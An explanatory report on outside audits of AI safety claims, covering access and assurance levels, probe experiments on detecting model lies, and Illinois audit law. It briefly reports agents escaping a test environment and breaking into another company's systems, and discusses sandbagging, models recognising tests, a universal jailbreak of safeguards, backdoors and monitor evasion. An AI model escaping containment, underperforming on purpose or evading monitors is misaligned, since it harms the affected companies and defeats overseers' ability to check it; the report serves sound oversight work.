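# Third-party audits of AI safety claims: access, choice of testing methods, and grounds for further demands

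## What an outside audit of an AI safety claim involves

In an AI safety audit, people from outside the company that built an AI model examine the company's claims about the model's safety. The practice is young, and much of its language comes from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as including two activities. Auditors check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and they evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, both activities require deep, secure access to non-public information.

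Four parties have a stake in the result. The developer trains the model, holds nearly all the evidence about it and makes the claim. The auditor checks the claim. In 2026 the auditor is typically a small research organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A regulator may set the standards the auditor applies, and in some cases may read the full report when everyone else gets a redacted one. The public, including customers, investors and insurers, bears the consequences if the claim is false and has almost no way to check it.

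Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for outside testing, even though developers test their own models extensively. First, a close-knit team tends to miss problems it isn't looking for. Second, a company that gains from an early release may press its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off in time for the launch. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in models before release, and developers then fixed them.

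Independent researchers who study public products do not have that conflict of interest, but they can test only the finished product with its filters on, not the models that a developer uses only internally or the versions with fewer guardrails that it gives to selected customers. They also cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that auditors who receive only the final version of a model shortly before launch also have too little access. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before launch, and many depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. Apollo was then preparing to work inside developers, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

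### What there is to look at

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model responds to any input. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The product that people use combines one or more checkpoints with other software, including standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search. Changing any of this other software can alter the product's behaviour even when the checkpoint stays the same, so an auditor has to establish that the configuration it tested is the one in use.

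Many of the systems at issue are agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools, for instance to edit files or run programs. A transcript is the record of what an agent was asked, wrote and did in one session, and is called a rollout if the session was part of training. Current models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The chain of thought can show why a model did something, but it may not fully explain the behaviour.

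With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while it handles an input. Much real access falls between the two. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with the guardrails off, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the surrounding software and written answers to a questionnaire. This is much more than a customer gets, but none of it let METR examine the weights.

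### Four kinds of claim

Some safety claims are about what a model cannot do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Such a claim covers what the model could do for a capable and determined user, including things nobody has yet asked of it. Auditors need more than a quiz on pathogens to check it, because a high score might reflect only ordinary microbiology knowledge, and a low score might not cover the practical steps that matter most.

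Other claims are about conduct, meaning that the model did not behave in a certain way over some period. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four statements that a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Subversion here means undermining the developer's means of aligning and controlling the model or its successors. The evidence for this claim is in records of what happened during the deployment, and one genuine counterexample refutes it. The claim could be true of a model that is able to subvert its developer, so a conduct claim cannot replace a claim about ability.

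A developer may also claim that a safeguard works, for example that its filters stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. How well a test supports that claim depends on how hard the tester tried to get past the filters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which specialists at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got prohibited cyber content out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. Safeguards that stop a casual user asking a blunt question could still fail against people prepared to do that much work. A monitor that scans transcripts for misconduct is also a safeguard, and the corresponding claim is that it would notice any misconduct that occurred.

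The remaining kind of claim is that the company followed a procedure, for example that it ran every test its safety policy requires before releasing a model and that the responsible manager approved the results. To check such a claim, the auditor needs access to documents and staff more than to the model. It compares the written policy with release checklists and decision records, and asks staff how the decision was actually made. Even a finding of full compliance is little evidence that the procedure was good.

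Testing methods are more mature for some of these claims than for others. OpenAI's playbook gives detailed advice on testing abilities and safeguards and on comparing models, but it explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or for a model's tendencies, which many claims about conduct depend on.

### What "we looked and found nothing" is worth

All four kinds of claim can rest on a search that found nothing, and the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find something that was there. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain ability, and runs a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would expose the ability nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). If the test would expose it only two times in ten, the probability falls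 only to about 44% (0.40 divided by 0.90), though the auditor could report both results in identical words.

For abilities, much of that difference comes from elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI cites the UK institute's tests on simulated computer networks, where the budget was measured in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried. An honest tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a weaker model. OpenAI advises describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as a ceiling on the model's ability.

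Even with extra effort, a test may be inconclusive, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, by letting the model understand that high scores might block its deployment or lead the developer to remove the ability. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone showed no sandbagging. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are still evidence of how the model would behave when it suspects nothing, but they are weaker evidence.

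Accountants have long had to say how far a reader can rely on their conclusions, and AI auditors have begun to borrow their terms. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020), the British text of an international standard for checking things other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance by their "engagement risk". This is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the matter itself, such as that the company's statement is sound. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only that, given the procedures carried out, nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the statement is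 materially wrong.

A clean limited-assurance conclusion thus formally states that the auditor looked and found nothing, which means little to a reader who does not know the procedures used. The standard still requires the work to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If an auditor can reach neither level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the report's users, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues adapt this vocabulary in a four-step scale for AI audits and put the best practice of early 2026 on the lowest step, limited assurance. They warn that audits on the lower two steps may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

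### Why access is a matter of dispute

The developer has a reasonable case for keeping control. Its staff know the systems far better than an outside tester, who will get inaccurate results if they set a model up badly. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the surrounding software condenses earlier context to keep what matters, so a tester who left that feature out would underestimate the model. Some of what an auditor wants is also dangerous to share. A description of a safeguard that is detailed enough for a reviewer may also help an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that exact replication of a test may be infeasible where it would expose trade secrets. Theft is a reasonable worry, since Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have already had research secrets stolen.

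The auditor cannot take the developer's selection of evidence on trust, because the selection can mislead even if nobody is lying. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled while a riskier system is outside the audit's scope. People also tend to show what is well documented, and the well-documented parts of a company may be the safest ones.

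The same difficulty arises with staff. When OpenAI announced a round of outside assessments in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could choose which employees Apollo Research spoke to and could withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to others. This helps less when assessors don't know whom to ask for or what they are missing.

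The auditor is also under some pressure. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it works with unreleased models and has free use of companies' products. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said this at the top of the account so that readers could allow for it.

Three questions follow from this conflict, and the answers largely determine what an audit is worth. The first is what the auditor receives at the start without having to show that anything is wrong, which is called its baseline access. The second is who chooses the methods. An auditor may check the developer's own tests and reasoning or test the model with its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as separate services, which it calls confirmation and robustness. The third is what justifies a further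 demand, meaning a request for records, access or tests beyond the baseline. Accepting any doubt as grounds exposes the developer to endless requests, but an auditor that must first prove the claim false needs the evidence it is asking for. A middle course is to require a specific deficiency, meaning an identified gap or error in the developer's evidence that could change whether the claim is supported.

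In a hypothetical case, a developer states that its monitor, an automated system that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, searched 10 million transcripts of agents working inside the company and found 400 cases of an agent exceeding its authority, all of them minor. That is one case in 25,000 transcripts. The result depends on what the monitor could recognise, which transcripts the developer gave it and who decided what counted as minor. An auditor who spent one minute on each transcript would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, to repeat the search by hand.

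## Which access and records each kind of claim requires

The developer in that example could hand over the full weights of its model without making the claim any more certain, because the claim is about what agents had already done, and the evidence for that is in the transcripts. A claim about an ability needs different evidence from a claim about conduct, a safeguard or a procedure, and some of the most sensitive access doesn't help at all with some claims. Developers and auditors often overlook this and argue about access as though it varied only in amount.

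### What can settle each claim

To check what a model cannot do, an auditor needs a more dangerous version of it than customers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper also proposes letting the auditor switch off the classifiers (the filters that screen inputs and outputs) and read the raw chain of thought. Without this access, an auditor who gets no help with a pathogen can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the auditor's own examples, can also bring out abilities that prompting misses.

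Records supplement the auditor's tests here. The auditor can use a list of the hazardous topics in the training data to decide where to look, and the developer's own test results may contradict the auditor's. Time and computing budget also matter a good deal, as the UK institute's cyber tests showed. Even with all of these, failing to find an ability doesn't fully prove that it is absent. Interviews are even weaker evidence, because staff know only what they have tried.

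For a claim about conduct, the auditor needs the records of the period in question, because running the model again shows what it tends to do now, which may differ. In a 2026 security breach, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved. This probably hindered them only slightly in establishing what the agents did, since the logs would show it, but it hindered them more in establishing why, because they could not change one detail of the situation and rerun the model to see whether the behaviour came back.

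A claim that something never happened covers every session, so the auditor also needs reason to think the archive is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling the logs, protecting employees who report omissions, and "compute accounting", which tracks where the company's computing power went so that a large run missing from the records would show up as unexplained use. They concede that compute accounting is technically hard and that less intensive audits will have to trust the developer's figures.

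To check a safeguard claim, an auditor needs access to the safeguard as deployed and permission to attack it, because a written list of safeguards shows only what the developer says it has. Seeing the score that a filter gives each attempt also helps, since it shows whether an attack nearly worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the UK and US institutes such scores, along with several versions of their filters, details of the design and known weaknesses. For a monitor that reads transcripts, the auditor needs to know the threshold at which it raises a flag, and needs some transcripts known to contain misconduct. Without those transcripts, the auditor can't tell whether a monitor that flags very little is missing misconduct or whether there was little to flag. Testing the model with its filters off shows how much harm would follow if they failed, but not how often they fail.

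Auditors check a procedural claim mainly through documents and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues propose interviewing people across safety, security, policy and product teams. Product staff may well remember a release differently from the safety staff who approved it. An auditor with access to the model can also repeat a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the developer ran them as described, though access to the weights adds almost nothing further.

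### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells the auditor about it, and how much time the auditor has.

In their scheme, black-box access can include several checkpoints, the helpful-only version and the chain of thought, because in each case the auditor still only sends and reads text. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the auditor's data, some internal activations and log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. Log-probabilities can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who can only sample needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with log-probabilities can estimate the answer's probability directly, at least if the answer is short enough to specify in advance.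 White-box access adds all the activations and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if an internal value changed slightly.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of information about a developer's training data, deployed configuration, internal tests and safeguards. For internal tests, minimal disclosure means bare assertions, such as OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure would have included the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure would have included the full reports and transcripts.

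They then combine the three dimensions into access levels, abbreviated AL:

- AL1 consists of black-box access and mostly minimal information, with fuller detail about safeguards. They consider it suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's test methods, and suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
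- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It is meant for the largest jumps in ability, especially where the decision to release depends on the result.

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, a figure from the European Union's Code of Practice, and the third allows more. Outside evaluators have often had much less time. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for even the lowest level. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during longer access, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the auditor tests a different version from the one released.

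Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an auditor's fine-tuning data could show an attacker how to get round the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors run tools through an interface. They regard AL2 as "clearly within reach". The case for AL3 is weaker, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, and the evidence that such methods find more came from models whose weights are public.

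The scale, which was designed for tests of dangerous abilities, also does not cover deployment logs or staff interviews. A developer could grant everything in AL3 and still leave an auditor unable to check a claim about past conduct or about how the company approved a release.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels cover the company as well as its models, and each one includes the access of the levels below it.

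| Level | Duration | What the auditor gains | What may still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; written statements and some interviews | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
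| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, and can catch negligence or a flattering selection of test results. AAL-3 is a larger step, because it covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude something. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to work even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

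They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

The sample conclusions show which kinds of claim each level can support. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. This is a claim about the model's ability, limited to what the testing found. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The AAL-3 conclusion is the first to cover the whole company, ruling out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. A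 developer's claim that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use is equally broad. An AAL-2 auditor could support it only by assuming that the sampled sessions resemble the rest and that nobody at the company is hiding anything.

The two scales classify some kinds of access differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to calculate a model's token probabilities, in the basic package of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access. An auditor who reports "black-box" testing therefore needs to list what it could see. More seriously, both scales rest on expert judgement, and neither group measured how often an auditor at a given level finds a real problem.

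### The dispute over black-box access

The best-known argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Casper also co-authored both scales, so the three works are less independent than they look. In Charnock and colleagues' summary of the argument, an auditor who can only try inputs will never cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the result depends heavily on which prompts the auditor thinks of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never type it.

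A 2025 experiment gave the argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams investigate a model with an objective that its trainers had concealed from them. By Goyal and colleagues' account, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only ordinary query access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and a developer may find one much easier to share than the other. Skill and luck could also have affected which team succeeded.

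### Measuring what access buys

Goyal and colleagues built artificial audits with known answers to measure the effect of access separately from that of data and compute, which an auditor might also ask for. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see (access), the number of queries or transcripts (data), and the size of the auditor's probe (compute). The probe is a small neural network that produces a verdict from whatever the auditor can see.

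For every combination of the three, they trained probes and scored them on cases the probes had not seen. They repeated this 64 times per combination, with fresh draws of the data and different random starting points. Then they drew curves through combinations with equal scores. If one curve joins "little access, many queries" to "much access, few queries", an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. This is not possible if extra queries never change the score.

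The first task was a fairness audit. The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

In a hiring model, the gap might be the difference between the shares of men and women it recommends. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, on synthetic data, and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. They gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and anyone who can query the model can see the outputs.

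In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence and otherwise resembled the real input as closely as possible. The auditor had to spot the false answers from 1,500 more small classifiers.

The score for this task is AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The number of false alarms depends on where the auditor sets the threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't determine it. On 10 million honest transcripts, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 wrong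 flags.

An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it made and however large its probe. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped only when the auditor could see more than the prediction, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 queries per model. Together, these gains brought the average score to roughly 0.69, so full access fell far short of solving the problem, although that average includes settings with a single query.

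The level of access needed also depended on how well the developer cheated. When the researchers used a cruder substitute, the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost every time. A more determined developer could presumably fake the internal layers too, but Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder because the fakes would have to be consistent across layers and queries.

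### Detecting lies in language models

The third task was closer to a real AI safety audit. The researchers used transcripts from four language models with public weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had answered whether simple statements were true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction told it either to be truthful or to deceive the user. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

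The table gives the average AUROC for the four models with the largest probe. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| A summary of the token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access made the biggest difference, and nearly all of the benefit came from a single layer. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layer access. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. This is useful for a developer worried about trade secrets, because access to one layer reveals much less than access to all of them.

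Results varied widely between models, which the average does not show. For Qwen, one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.98, against 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without any layer. For Gemma, both scored 0.93. For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts scored higher, 0.88 to 0.85. A rule that auditors must always have a certain layer, or that they never need one, would be wrong for at least one of these four models.

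These scores also come from an easy version of the problem, because the probes were tested on the same type of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other types without retraining, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. Llama's probe scored 0.49 in this setting with full access, which is no better than guessing, and 0.57 with only text and token probabilities. Extra training transcripts made the deeper probes slightly worse on average. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to detect traces of being told to lie, which are absent when a model lies for some other reason.

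Deeper access helped with some unfamiliar lies. When Qwen falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. But overall, scores on unfamiliar lies were much lower and much less consistent than scores on familiar ones. They are also the better guide to a real audit, because an auditor seldom knows in advance what form misconduct will take.

### How far the experiment reaches

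Two of the three tasks used tiny networks with five inputs and three internal layers. They show how access can matter in principle, but the effects may not be the same size in a commercial model. The third used full-size language models on one narrow problem with benchmark data. None of the tasks tested for a dangerous ability, and none gave the auditor weights to modify or training data to read, both of which the successful team in the 2025 game had.

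The scores are also only lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might get more out of the text alone or the deeper layers. A simple statistical model with no internal layers of its own caught lies about as well as the best probes, which suggests that probe design did not limit the results on familiar lies. It is still unknown whether a different design would handle unfamiliar lies better.

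The researchers could train and score their probes because they had labels showing which answers were lies. An auditor would have to create those labels, for instance by instructing the model to lie, but that approach transferred badly. The grid is a research tool for learning what to ask for, and an auditor could not run it during an audit.

"Compute" in this experiment means the size of the probe, so the finding that it matters little for catching lies doesn't conflict with the UK institute's finding that a model does better on cyber tasks with a larger token budget. Running the roughly 21,000 transcripts of the original lie through the four models took 2.4 hours of GPU time in total. For this sort of test, an auditor is much more likely to lack access or labelled examples than computing power.

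### When deeper access is worth demanding

Other experiments complicate the 2024 argument further. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave an AI investigator various tools in addition to ordinary chat and counted how often it identified behaviours hidden in a set of test models. The most successful were black-box tools with supporting software. In one group of models that had undergone adversarial training, five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In another group, white-box tools made almost no difference. An auditor with access to a model's weights may therefore still lack a tool that makes good use of them.

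*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activations directly to see whether its predictions shift. The method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test had found little. The researchers then used a different black-box test to confirm that the bias was real. The original black-box test was therefore a poor one, and although the researchers used white-box access to learn where to look, they didn't need it to demonstrate the bias.

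Casper and colleagues' conclusion that black-box access is insufficient holds for some claims, but for others the auditor mainly needs better tests or more queries. This partly resolves a disagreement between the newer studies. Charnock and colleagues hold that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", and give the example of backdoors, which are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Both can be right, because finding an unknown trigger is a very different task from estimating the average of a model's outputs.

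An auditor makes the strongest case for more access by describing two situations, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, that would look the same through the access it already has. In the case of the manipulated answers, an auditor who saw only the predictions couldn't tell honest developers from dishonest ones after 1,400 queries per model. Deliberate underperformance can create the same problem. If a model that lacks an ability and a model that conceals it give the same wrong answers, and neither one's chain of thought shows signs of concealment, more questions of the same kind won't separate them. Fine-tuning or examining the activations might, and the auditor can ask for either without first proving that the model is hiding anything.

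An auditor has a weak case for deeper access when a larger sample would answer the question, as in the fairness audit and with many claims about how often a model does something in ordinary use. The developer can reasonably offer higher query limits and more time instead. That offer is less convincing for lie detection, where extra transcripts made up for the missing layer in some models but left a wide gap in others. A sensible first request there would be for access to one layer and a modest set of labelled transcripts. Before asking anyone to rely on a finding of no lies, the auditor would have to show that its detector works on kinds of lie it was not trained on.

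The same reasoning favours records over model internals for claims about conduct and procedure. The auditor of the 10 million transcripts has a strong case for seeing how the developer assembled the archive, what threshold the monitor used, and a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify unless the claim also depended on something the transcripts can't show, such as whether the agents' written reasoning was honest.

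## What the law lets auditors and regulators demand

Even if an auditor has a strong case for seeing a random sample of transcripts, the developer doesn't have to provide it unless a contract or law requires it. Most audits rely on a contract, which the developer is free not to sign. Few legislatures have imposed a duty instead. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) identified only one American AI law that requires a third-party audit, and Illinois had just enacted it.

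Private auditors have only the rights that a statute or contract gives them, and the developer usually chooses and pays them. Public authorities make demands in their own name and can impose a fine or ask a court for one. Illinois relies on a private auditor and lets its own officials inspect very little, while the European Union gives its strongest powers to public authorities and leaves most private evaluators to negotiate.

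### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client guide from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

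The auditor checks compliance with one part of the Act, Section 10, which requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The developer must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

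Most of this is a check on procedure, against a standard the developer largely writes for itself. For example, the Act requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not set how much outside testing is enough. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to have outside specialists attack every filter before release, but has almost nothing to check if the developer promised outside testing "where appropriate".

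Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit may have to check more than procedure. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section arguably has to consider whether that is true. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could be wrong about its model and still comply. To judge whether that exception applies, the auditor would need to see what the developer knew when it made the statement, including any internal test results that cast doubt on it.

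The auditor must be competent, must have experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety, and can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays, but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
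- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Nothing on this list expressly requires the auditor to report what the developer refused to show. A careful reader might infer this from the description of the information reviewed, unless the developer has redacted that part.

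### Who decides what is "reasonably necessary"

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" to carry out the auditor's obligations, including unredacted versions of everything the Act makes the developer publish. Because access depends on what the auditor has to do, the duty to assess internal controls in detail considerably strengthens its case for more material. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart, for example, whether a safety manager has real authority.

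In return, the developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules could also limit which tests the auditor can run. If the auditor may read transcripts on a company laptop but not copy them, it can't run its own software on a million of them unless the developer allows that software on company machines.

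The Illinois Act names no agency or arbitrator to settle disagreements about what is necessary. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's list of penalized violations includes failing to have the required audit, but does not separately include refusing the auditor a document. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without enough evidence is not the audit the Act requires, and a court would have to decide. The auditor cannot bring that case, because the Act creates no private right to sue.

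So in practice the developer makes the first decision. The auditor can accept it, negotiate, criticise it in the report or resign. Resigning puts some pressure on a developer that still needs an audit that year, but the developer may find a less demanding replacement. An auditor would be wise to agree on access and a way to settle disputes in its contract before starting work.

The auditor's best legal argument may come from another clause, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are established rules that require auditors to gather enough suitable evidence to support their opinion. The Act does not name those rules or any others, and frontier AI auditing is too new to have an equivalent. If a court applied the accountants' rules, a developer that withheld essential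 evidence would make a lawful audit impossible. The clause would help auditors much less if the court looked to what AI auditors usually do, because Brundage and colleagues judge that the best practice of early 2026 provides only limited assurance.

### Records or tests

It is also unclear whether an Illinois auditor can insist on testing a model. The Act entitles the auditor to "materials" but does not mention models, systems or interviews with staff, and it does not require the developer to run a new test at the auditor's request. The most natural reading is that the auditor can demand existing records.

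An auditor could still argue for more, because the Act does not define "materials" and its list of examples is explicitly incomplete. If the developer committed to a certain test in its framework and its records of that test look unreliable, repeating a sample of the test might be the only good way to check compliance. The developer would probably reply that a compliance audit covers what the company did, and that its records show this. That is a reasonable reply when the claim is about a past test, but when the claim is about what the model can do, an auditor who relies on records alone could repeat the developer's mistakes.

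The developer with 10 million transcripts must cover risks from internal use in its Illinois framework, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. If the framework relies on the monitor to control that risk, the auditor probably has a strong claim to the monitor's settings and a sample of the transcripts it did not flag, since these are existing records of a promised safeguard. The auditor has a weaker claim to run the monitor on new transcripts with planted examples of misconduct, because that would be a new test.

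Illinois officials get less access than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one. Officials also receive the risk summaries and, within 72 hours, reports of serious safety incidents. The Act does not empower them to test a model themselves or to send the auditor back for more evidence.

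### California regulates the auditor

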